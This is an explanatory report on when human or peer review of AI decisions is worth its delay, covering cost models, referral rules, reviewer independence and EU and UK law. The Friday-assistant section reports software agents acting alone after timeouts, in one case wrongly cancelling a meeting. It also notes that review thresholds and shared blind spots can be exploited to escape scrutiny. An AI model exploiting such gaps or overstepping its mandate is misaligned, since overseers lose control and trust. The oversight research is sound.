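# Independent Human and Peer Review of AI Decisions: When It Is Appropriate and How It Works Under Time Pressure

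## What it means to review an AI decision

Reviewing an AI decision means that someone who did not make it, and who has the power to change it, examines that particular decision or action. A loan officer who reopens an automated refusal is doing this, and so is a doctor who checks an AI reading of a scan before it reaches the patient. A laboratory that tests a model before release is not, because it approves the system as a whole rather than examining an individual case. AI systems now make or influence decisions about jobs, credit, medical cover, network security and the use of force, and many laws require a person to review them. How much a reviewer can help depends heavily on when they receive the case and how long it can wait.

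Suppose a factory runs its production line from a server. At two in the morning, an AI security system detects that someone has logged in to the server from an unfamiliar address with an administrator's password and is listing the other machines on the network. This may be an intruder, or a contractor installing an update that nobody entered in the calendar. The system proposes disconnecting the server from the network. That would confine an intruder to one machine, but if the person is a contractor, it would stop the line unnecessarily and might ruin the half-finished goods on it.

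Two pieces of official advice apply to a server that sits on the office network and also runs a production line, and they differ on how much software should do without a person involved. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), from the American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, warns that false alarms from AI can cause needless downtime in industrial plants. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, covers computer networks in general and is more permissive. It suggests that organisations consider letting security software contain some threats automatically, for instance by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. It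 adds that deliberately delaying containment to watch an intruder and gather evidence can give the attacker time to compromise other systems.

### Before, during and after

Prior review finishes before the AI's decision takes effect. For example, if an AI proposes a shutdown to stop a suspected intruder, the on-call engineer reads the logs, calls the contractor, and then approves or refuses the shutdown. This can prevent a mistaken shutdown, but it cannot stop an intruder from acting during the review.

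Under live supervision the system acts while a person watches and can stop it within a limited time. The security system might announce that it will cut the server off in five minutes unless someone objects, or cut it off at once with an engineer at the console ready to reconnect it. The intruder has little time, and a mistake stops production for minutes instead of a night, provided the engineer is alert and watching the right screen.

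Later review, by appeal or audit, comes after the decision has taken effect. The morning shift can reconnect the server and adjust the system so that the next contractor does not set it off, but the night's output is already lost. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a milder case, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers after the students have received them.

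Later review does less for the individual case, but it can affect more cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that transcribes interviews less accurately for some applicants than for others. The person handling one interview can ignore the AI's score and reassess that applicant, while a second overseer, responsible for the whole system, can switch off the scoring for everyone.

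Prior review and live supervision are sharply distinct, even though they can look similar. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare two neighbouring steps on a widely used scale of automation. On one, the computer acts only if a person approves. On the next, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. They call the approving person a gate, because nothing proceeds without approval, and the vetoing person a switch, because the process runs by itself until someone stops it.

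The difference matters most when no reviewer responds in time and the system takes a preset action, called the timeout default. With a gate, the factory's server stays connected and any intruder keeps access, whereas a switch disconnects the server and stops the production line. Darktrace's *What is OT and ICS?*, a security vendor's product page, describes a system that customers can set, device by device, to respond autonomously or to wait for a person to confirm. Whoever picks the setting chooses in advance which error the factory risks when no engineer responds.

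### Who reviews

The nearest reviewer is usually a colleague in the same chain of command, such as the night analyst whose manager bought the security system. This colleague knows the site and can respond quickly, but may not feel free to disagree. Poland's employment offices had this problem between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but local managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited them from doing so, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

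An independent reviewer took no part in the original decision and does not answer to those who did. A peer reviewer, such as a second radiologist or another control engineer, has the expertise the decision calls for. An outside body, such as a court, a regulator or an expert panel, is usually furthest from the decision and takes longest to reach. To review a decision in the sense used here, rather than only advise on it, the body also needs the power to change it. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, had an external advisory group when it used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how the algorithm was used.

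Independence and expertise are separate properties, and organisations often have to trade one for the other. The engineer who built the production line can quickly tell whether a login at two in the morning makes sense, but may also have chosen the security system or report to a plant manager whose bonus depends on output. An auditor from another firm has no such ties but may be unable to interpret the network traffic between the machines. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws a related distinction between domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Oversight training alone does not make a reviewer a peer.

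Experience with a system can even reduce a reviewer's independence. Baum and Laux imagine a clinician who has worked for a long time with an AI early-warning system in intensive care and has come to see danger in patients the way the model represents it. The clinician can still overrule the system, but no longer judges independently of it. Where the person at the front line cannot be independent, Baum and Laux propose placing someone who is at a higher level, to look across many cases.

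The last candidate is another AI system, which can answer in seconds and never sleeps. Here the usual tests of independence break down. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two AI systems can satisfy all three conditions and still share their blind spots, because they descend from the same model or learned from the same public data. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a measurable property of a pair, using this ratio:

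ρ = (rate at which errors get past both) ÷ (first system's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on errors from elsewhere)

Suppose the first system errs in 10% of cases, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors planted from other sources. If the two fail independently, errors should get past both in 2% of all cases. If the actual figure is 6%, then ρ, the ratio of actual to expected joint failures, is 3, and the reviewer catches only 40% of the first system's errors, compared with 80% of the planted ones.

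Ghanem reports no new measurements and offers the argument partly as a set of hypotheses, but the earlier studies cited support it. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that the errors of AI models grow more alike as the models become more capable. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) combined five models by majority vote on programming problems and got less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have given. A second model therefore helps, but less than a fully independent reviewer would. People make overlapping errors too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

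A reviewer's independence also depends on when they see the other judgement. Two reviewers can work in sequence, with the second checking the first, or in parallel, with neither seeing the other's verdict. The EDPS notes that working in parallel limits the first judgement's influence on the second. Ghanem applies the same idea to people and machines, and proposes that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This takes longer because the reviewer has to start from the raw evidence.

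### Two clocks

Which kinds of review are possible depends on two lengths of time. The time to harm is how long a decision can wait before the delay causes serious loss. The review time is how long a sound review takes, including reaching the reviewer, gathering the evidence, forming a judgement and acting on it. Ghanem compares them by dividing the time available for the decision by the time a competent person needs. When the result is below one, nobody can properly approve each action in advance, and the remaining options are to let the machine act within limits that people set beforehand or not to automate the action.

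For the factory, the first clock can be estimated from what the security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to the move onto another system. After that move, cutting off one server no longer contains the attack. CrowdStrike put the average breakout time of criminal intruders in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. If the engineer needs ten minutes to wake up and log in, twenty to read the logs and ten to reach the contractor, the ratio of average breakout time to review time is 29 to 40, or about 0.7. The actual ratio is even lower, because the intruder's clock started at the first access and not at the alarm.

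Other decisions have very different timescales. Only the intrusion row below is based on a measurement. The other rows give rough orders of magnitude, and individual cases can fall well outside them.

| Decision | Typical time to harm | What waiting risks |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence: whether to fire at an incoming object | Seconds | The object hits its target |
| Network intrusion: whether to cut off a machine | Minutes (average breakout 29 minutes, per CrowdStrike) | The intruder spreads to other machines |
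| Urgent medical cover: whether to pay for treatment | Hours | The patient's condition worsens |
| Hiring: whether to reject an applicant | Weeks | The post stays empty or the applicant goes elsewhere |

An organisation can sometimes gain time for review by taking a holding action, a reversible step that limits harm while someone reviews the case. For example, a factory that suspects an intruder on a server could block the server's connections to the office network but keep its link to the production line, which would contain the intruder without stopping work. Microsoft describes a similar form of containment in its Defender security software that keeps compromised critical machines running. It also offers full automatic isolation for workstations, which expires after a set time and which staff can lift sooner.

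A step is a holding action only if somebody can undo it in practice. Ghanem would let an AI system isolate a production machine without approval if automatic restoration has been tested successfully, and would otherwise require a person to approve each isolation. Even with restoration, reconnecting a server does not recover the hours that the line stood still. Whether isolation is worthwhile therefore depends on the probability of an intruder, the harm an intruder could do, and the loss from stopping the line.

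### Measuring a review

A reviewer with enough time and authority may still agree with the machine when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An example of the first is the engineer who sees a red intrusion warning and approves the cut without calling the contractor. An example of the second is when the security system does not flag another server, so nobody checks it.

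Four terms describe how well a review works. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that a reviewer notices and corrects. A wrongful override occurs when a reviewer reverses a correct AI decision. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly. The referral rule determines which AI decisions go to a reviewer.

Suppose the factory's system proposes 100 cuts in a year, of which 10 are mistaken. One engineer blocks 6 of the mistaken cuts and wrongly blocks 9 correct ones, which gives a catch rate of 60% and an overturn rate of 15%. Another engineer blocks 15 proposals at random and so has the same overturn rate, but will on average catch only one or two of the ten mistakes. Organisations usually know their overturn rate, because calculating it doesn't require knowing who was right, but it is a poor measure of review quality. So is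 the rate of agreement. The EDPS reports that an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That would be excellent if the system were right 95% of the time and the officers objected in exactly the other cases, but alarming if they had stopped checking.

Reviewers can catch only the errors that the referral rule sends them. If the factory sends only proposed cuts to its engineers, no engineer will see an intrusion that the system overlooked. Add ten overlooked intrusions to the ten mistaken cuts, and the first engineer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30% without any change in skill. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence, though it did not observe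 any reviewers at work. Checking a random sample does not depend on what the system flags, but it leaves most people's cases unexamined and, according to the EDPS, usually finds errors only after they have caused harm.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether review works comes in several forms, which are useful for different questions. Mathematical models show when a delay is justified, given figures for error and harm that must come from elsewhere. Legal texts establish what an organisation must do, but not whether anyone does it or whether it helps.

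Controlled experiments give the best estimates of how often reviewers catch AI errors and how often they override correct decisions, because the researchers know the right answer to every case. But participants often face more errors than they would at work and have less to lose. Field studies cover caseworkers, judges and doctors working under real pressure, but the researchers may never learn the correct decision, and other changes in the workplace can obscure the effect of the review.

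Records of appeals and approvals in working systems cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they mostly provide overturn rates. For appeals, those rates cover only the decisions that people chose to contest. Reports on single accidents and attacks can reconstruct what a reviewer saw and did minute by minute. Investigators rarely write such reports when the review worked, so the reports cannot show how often review fails.

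## When review is worth the delay: models and calculations

Holding a decision for review causes some loss even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Review is worthwhile if it prevents a larger loss. When the alarm goes off, the choice is whether to let the AI disconnect the factory server at once or make it wait for an engineer's approval.

### The basic condition

If the AI acts alone, it is wrong with probability p and each wrong decision costs L, so the expected loss per decision is p·L. In the factory, L is the cost of stopping the production line because of a contractor. Stopping it because of a real intruder costs the same with or without a review, so the comparison can leave that cost out.

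With a reviewer, the expected loss has four parts:

- Wrong decisions that the reviewer misses cost p·(1 − d)·L, where d is the catch rate.
- Wrongful overrides cost (1 − p)·f·M, where f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses and M is the loss from each reversal. Here M is the damage done by an intruder who stays connected.
- The reviewer's own time costs c.
- The delay costs w·t, where w is the loss per minute and t is the length of the review in minutes.

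Prior review pays when these four add up to less than p·L. Subtracting the missed errors from both sides gives the condition:

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c + w·t

As an invented example, suppose 10% of the proposed cuts are mistaken, the engineer catches 60% of those, and a mistaken cut costs £50,000. Review then prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.6 × £50,000 = £3,000 per proposal. The engineer also blocks 1% of correct cuts, and each of these errors costs £100,000, for an average of 0.9 × 0.01 × £100,000 = £900 per proposal. The call-out costs another £100. Subtracting both costs from the £3,000 leaves £2,000, so if waiting costs £200 a minute, the review can take at most 10 minutes.

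The £200 a minute is an average over all alarms: waiting costs nothing when the login belongs to a contractor and about £222 a minute when it belongs to an intruder. The 40-minute review from the earlier example would cost £8,000 in delay, four times what the factory can afford. At these costs, the system should cut the server off without waiting for review.

A more accurate AI makes prior review harder to justify. If only 5% of proposals are mistaken, the time limit falls from 10 minutes to just over 2. Below about 3.5%, the engineer's wrongful overrides and call-out fee cost more than the caught errors would have, even if the review is instant. Higher stakes justify a longer wait. If a mistaken cut cost £500,000, review would be worth a delay of up to 145 minutes.

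That last figure also shows a weakness of the formula, which assumes that every minute of delay adds the same loss. But the loss jumps when the intruder reaches a second machine, which takes 29 minutes on average according to CrowdStrike. The formula also requires a price for every harm, which is easier to find for a stopped production line than for a person wrongly refused a job. Colorado law uses a list of factors instead of a formula.

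### Reviewing afterwards instead

The factory's third option is later review, with the server cut off at once. Suppose this recovers a share r of the loss from a mistaken cut, and the engineer is equally accurate and costs the same either way. The two policies then differ in only two respects. Prior review costs w·t in delay, while later review leaves a loss of p·d·(1 − r)·L on the mistakes that the engineer catches. Prior review is better only when

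w·t < p·d·(1 − r)·L

If the engineer can undo 80% of the damage by reconnecting the server, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 × £50,000 = £600, or 3 minutes of delay. A review that takes between 3 and 10 minutes is therefore better than no review but worse than a later one. The factory could easily overlook this range if it only compares a review with no review.

Later review still involves £900 in wrongful overrides and the £100 fee, so with these figures it is worthwhile only if it can recover more than a third of the loss. It would not be worthwhile after a missile launch or the deletion of an archive, because too little of the loss could be recovered. For the server, the recoverable share shrinks as the stoppage continues, so the review has to happen within the hour, not the next morning.

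Assuming that both kinds of review are equally accurate favours prior review, because a later reviewer has no deadline and can ring the contractor and wait for an answer. If later review caught 80% of mistakes instead of 60%, it would recover £3,200 per proposal. Prior review prevents only £3,000 in losses, so later review would be better even if prior review caused no delay.

### How long to look

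So far the catch rate has been a fixed number, but a reviewer who takes longer should catch more. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with a simple curve in which the first minutes of checking remove the most errors, each further minute removes fewer, and some errors survive however long the reviewer looks.

Suppose that, given t minutes, the engineer catches a share d = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/5)) of mistaken cuts, which approaches a maximum of 80% as t increases. The other figures stay the same.

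| Minutes of review | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of review and delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | £1,320 | £1,400 | −£80 |
| 5 | 51% | £2,530 | £2,000 | £530 |
| 7 | 60% | £3,010 | £2,400 | £610 |
| 10 | 69% | £3,460 | £3,000 | £460 |
| 15 | 76% | £3,800 | £4,000 | −£200 |

The best review takes about 7 minutes. After that, another minute of checking would prevent less than £200 of loss. A two-minute review is worse than none, because it has the same fee and wrongly overrides as many correct decisions as a longer review but catches few mistakes. In practice, a hurried engineer may override more correct decisions, which would make the short review even worse.

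The comparison with later review changes more sharply. On this curve, a three-minute check catches only 36% of mistakes, so acting first and reviewing afterwards leaves £360 of unrecovered loss, while the delay for prior review costs £600. Later review is now better at every review length, including the three-minute window where prior review was better before.

### Which cases to refer

The calculation above treats all proposals alike, but some are much more likely to be wrong than others. A referral rule applies the condition to each proposal separately. With the server figures and a five-minute review that has a 60% catch rate, the break-even chance of error is about 6.8%. The system should refer a proposed cut if its chance of being wrong is higher than that, and otherwise act.

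Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the classic rule of this kind, known as the reject option. The machine declines to answer when its chance of error exceeds a fixed penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates the rule with a penalty of 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong answer, so the machine answers only if its chance of being right exceeds 80%. Chow's rule matches the basic condition for a reviewer who never errs. For the five-minute server review, such a reviewer would lower the break-even point from 6.8% to 2.2%, so it would be worth referring many more cases.

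*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the machine misestimates its chance of error, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case.

With language models, these misestimates can be large. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement to measure confidence. This measure was informative on mathematics problems. On medical exam questions, accuracy barely changed with agreement below 100%, and even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. In simulations on the medical questions, a referral rule that took the scores at face value fell short of the best possible rule by 20 to 65 times as much as the best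 rule that learned from experts' corrections.

Chow's rule also does not account for who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced "learning to defer" to correct this. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, if a reviewer is biased against a group, the model should refer fewer of that group's cases to that reviewer.

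*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the rule in its simplest form. If all errors are equally serious and review carries no penalty, the system should refer a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% in one diagnosis and 95% in another, and the doctor would be right 60% of the time on the first and 98% on the second. Chow's rule with a review penalty of 0.2 refers the first case and keeps the second, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's rule keeps the first and refers the second.

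They also argue for training the model and the referral rule together. In their example, a simple model has to classify two groups of cases but cannot fit both, while an expert classifies the larger group perfectly. The model does badly on both groups when trained alone, but joint training lets it specialise in the smaller group and refer the rest to the expert. However, joint training needs a record of the expert's decisions and must be repeated if a different expert takes over.

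*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The agent asks for help when the chance that help would materially improve its output exceeds a threshold. The user limits "missed support", the share of cases where help would have made a difference but the agent went ahead alone. The agent learns whether help was useful only when it asks, so it also asks in a small, random share of cases below the threshold. In tests on medical diagnosis, mathematics, household planning and database queries, agents using this method asked for help far less often than a model deciding for itself, with similar or lower missed support. In some tests the helper was a software tool rather than a person.

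An organisation can also set the threshold by experiment before letting the system act alone. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which one AI drafts an answer and another scores it. Experts first judge a set of pilot answers. The method then tests rules for releasing answers without review, keeps those whose error rate is statistically shown to be below a chosen limit, and picks the one that releases the most answers. On questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as experts judged more pilot answers, and about 1.2% of released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that trusted consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

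This approach works best where some errors are tolerable. To show with 95% confidence that a single rule errs less than 5% of the time, experts need to check 59 pilot answers and find no errors. To show that it errs less than 0.1% of the time, they need almost 3,000 answers without an error.

### Asking, waiting and taking back control

A rule for when to ask a person doesn't settle what to do if the person fails to answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in software assistants called Fridays, which the researchers' group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. A Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, order meals and volunteer the user for presentations, and it had to decide when to ask first.

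In an early version, a Friday that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the Friday decided alone. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out. Another followed a rule it had learned and postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

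Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with "transfer-of-control strategies", sequences of steps planned in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent acts. A step marked D allows more time, for instance by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. Under the strategy HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and finally acts.

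The agent should take back control when waiting longer is expected to cost more than the benefit of having the human decide. In the server example, the engineer's judgement is worth £2,000 before the cost of delay, and each minute of delay costs £200, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the engineer has at least a 10% chance of answering in the next minute. Users of the Fridays took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. At those speeds, the server's system should wait for an engineer at a desk but act at once if the engineer is out with a handheld.

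Scerri and colleagues also found that a time limit is not always useful. If the chance of an answer stays the same from minute to minute, and each minute of delay does no more harm than the last, waiting is as worthwhile after an hour of silence as it was at the start. The system should then either wait until the person answers or not ask at all. A limit makes sense when each minute of delay does more harm than the last, or when silence suggests that the engineer is asleep.

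Gaining time helps most when an answer is neither very unlikely nor very likely. Someone who is unlikely to respond will probably not use the extra time, and someone who responds quickly does not need it. The factory could gain time through a holding action. Suppose blocking the server's link to the office network costs £300 and reduces the cost of delay from £200 to £40 a minute. The remaining £1,700 then pays for 42 minutes, just enough for the engineer who needs 40.

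No single strategy was best in every situation, so the final version of Friday chose one based on the user's location, the importance of the meeting and the harm a postponement would do. The researchers judged its thousands of choices consistently sensible. Users could also forbid particular actions, which protected them from errors in the estimated harm.

### Fitting the work into the hours

These rules assume that a reviewer is available. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available minutes. If an insurer's AI refuses 1,200 claims a day and each needs 8 minutes of review, the reviews take 160 hours. Twenty reviewers working six hours each have only 120 hours, so either a quarter of the refusals go unread or the average review shrinks to 6 minutes. Naito cites research on shortened reviews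 at patent offices, which found that when promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were of lower average validity.

The largest platforms cannot have people review every post. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, report that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. If each reviewer worked 160 hours a month without a pause, they would have about a seventh of a second per post.

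Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. The growth rates are assumptions, and the calculation is meant for places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices and courts. It would not apply to a hospital where the number of patients fixes the caseload.

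Reviewers can have enough hours overall and still keep urgent cases waiting, because alarms do not arrive at even intervals. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard queueing formula, in which the average wait depends on how busy the reviewer is:

average wait = (share of time busy ÷ share of time idle) × variability factor × average review time

The variability factor grows when some cases take much longer than others. With a factor of 1 and reviews that average 8 minutes, a new case waits an average of 8 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 32 minutes at 80% busy, and more than two and a half hours at 95%. The engineer must be idle four-fifths of the time to finish 8-minute reviews within the factory's 10-minute limit on average. The cost of keeping someone available but mostly idle should be included in c, so £100 per call may be far too low. A backlog can also form when many cases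 arrive at once, as happened with requests from San Francisco's robotaxis.

A referral rule can become stricter as the queue grows. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system refers a case only if the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from the review plus the loss from making later cases wait. Their simulations set the loss from a review at a quarter of the loss from an error, so the best rule never referred an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when the queue was empty, and it referred fewer as the queue lengthened. Lykouris and Weng propose a similar rule for content moderation and show that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time in quiet periods and overload them in busy ones.

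Reviewers may adjust in the same way without being told to. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers glance at each AI output and check it properly only if the apparent risk is high enough to justify delaying everything else in the queue. When risky outputs became more common, the threshold for a proper check rose from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%, so reviewers stopped checking outputs with a one-in-five chance of being wrong. They skip these checks because that is the best use of their limited time, not because they are tired or complacent, so reminding them to be careful would not solve the problem.

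Bartolucci and Vivo note that an attacker who learns which cases escape scrutiny can concentrate attacks just below the threshold, and they suggest making some of the checks random. Their model also counts the work created when missed errors lead to complaints or repairs. In one example, AI assistance cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but waiting times rose unless the team was already close to its capacity, because a few failures took so long to fix.

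### What a second reviewer adds

Adding another reviewer raises the catch rate, but the gain depends on whether the two overlook the same things. If each misses a share m of errors, and k is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + k·m·(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second reviewer then catches 45% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 90%. Ghanem's ratio of actual to expected joint failures would be 5.5.

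A second engineer also adds costs at the factory. Suppose each engineer has a 60% catch rate and either can block a cut. If they err independently, the pair catches 84% of mistaken cuts, which prevents a further £1,200 of loss per proposal. But the pair also blocks almost twice as many correct cuts, at an extra cost of about £890, and the second call-out costs £100. The net gain is about £210. With a correlation of 0.5 in both kinds of error, it falls to about £50. These figures assume the two work in parallel. One extra minute of waiting for the second engineer would eliminate nearly all of the £210 gain, or all of the £50 gain.

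### Which inputs anyone knows

Most organisations can find out what a reviewer costs, how long a review takes and how many cases arrive. The other inputs are harder to find, and the answer is sensitive to them. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in the original server example.

| Change | Longest worthwhile review |
|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes |
| AI wrong in 20% of cases instead of 10% | 25 minutes |
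| Catch rate 40% instead of 60% | 5 minutes |
| Wrongful overrides 3% instead of 1% | 1 minute |
| Delay costs £50 a minute instead of £200 | 40 minutes |

The wrongful override rate has a large effect because it applies to the 90% of proposals that are correct. An engineer who blocked 9 of 90 correct cuts, as in the earlier example, would have a rate of 10%. Wrongful overrides would then cost £9,000 per proposal, three times the loss that review prevents, and even an instant review would lose money. Yet a factory may never learn that a blocked cut was correct unless the intruder goes on to do visible damage.

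The AI's error rate is hard to learn for a similar reason. Saketos and colleagues point out that when a system accepts an AI answer without review, nobody finds out whether the answer was wrong. If a rule treats the AI as accurate after too few reviews, it stops referring cases and so cuts off the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their solution is to assume the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, which means referring more cases at the start.

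The available catch rates come from experiments with other people doing other tasks. To measure its own catch rate, an organisation would have to plant known errors or establish the right answers independently. Madras and colleagues tested their method on partly simulated decision-makers because real decisions were difficult to obtain and evaluate. Bartolucci and Vivo add that the burden of missed errors can be seen only if someone tracks cases after review, for long enough to include the rare failures that take the most time.

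Even a careful organisation can't estimate an error rate precisely from a small number of decisions. Suppose the factory reviews all 100 cuts proposed in a year, correctly determines whether each one is a mistake, and finds 10 mistakes. The system's long-run error rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even if everything else were known exactly, the longest worthwhile review would then be between 2 and 22 minutes.

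## What the law requires of a human review

Legislators decide when a person must review an AI decision, but they do not know the error rates and catch rates that the calculation needs. Their laws show what they think a review requires and when it is not worth having. Most of these laws protect people from decisions about themselves, such as a refused loan or a lost job, so they do not cover disconnecting the factory's server. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, expressly excludes firewalls and other cybersecurity technology.

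### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore allows the human review to take place after the decision, at the person's request.

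An obvious way to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions is to have an employee approve whatever the system proposes. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an employee who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

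In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule on automated decisions even harder to avoid, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because the bank could say that its loan officer had made the decision and would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judgment does not set a threshold for how much reliance is too much, so a lender whose staff sometimes depart from the score can still argue that the rule does not apply.

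Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and said that members of a risk team had made the final decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had failed to show that the team's role was much more than symbolic. A company that relies on human involvement therefore needs evidence of what its staff did in the particular case, not just evidence that it has a review team.

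The UK has since relaxed the general restriction. Articles 22A to 22D of its version of the GDPR, in force since February 2026, let organisations make significant decisions by automated means using most kinds of personal data. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

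This approach relies on later review to correct mistakes. It works well when a reviewer can undo most of the harm, as when a company wrongly refuses someone a phone contract but can grant it the next day. It works less well for people who never realise that a machine made the decision or do not know that they can object.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other relevant factors into account. They also need real authority to disagree with the recommendation, which some advisers in Poland's employment offices lacked in practice.

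### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

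Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to examine every decision. A hiring system could comply even if nobody read most applicants' scores, provided that somebody could monitor the system and intervene. The article also does not give rejected applicants a right to a review, which has to come from the GDPR or national law. Warning reviewers about automation bias helps only modestly if they skip checks because they are short of time, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model suggests.

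Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as when a station camera matches a passer-by's face to a watch list. Nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, the Act's explanatory recitals allow both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. Two officers who see the same blurred image and the same match score may well make the same mistake, so the second adds less protection than an independent reviewer would.

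The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these same settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The recitals add that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs is enough. Those logs can show that two people recorded a verification, but not that the second person looked at the face before seeing the first person's answer.

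The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Platform workers and Canadian officials

EU legislators gave stronger protection to people who find work through apps. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of other significant decisions, such as a refusal to pay for a job, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

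Under the directive, platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, and may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding a decision. Few other laws address staffing, although a reviewer with a thousand cases a day has little chance to use even full authority. The two-week limit is short by legal standards, but a driver who depends on the app for income may already be behind on rent by then.

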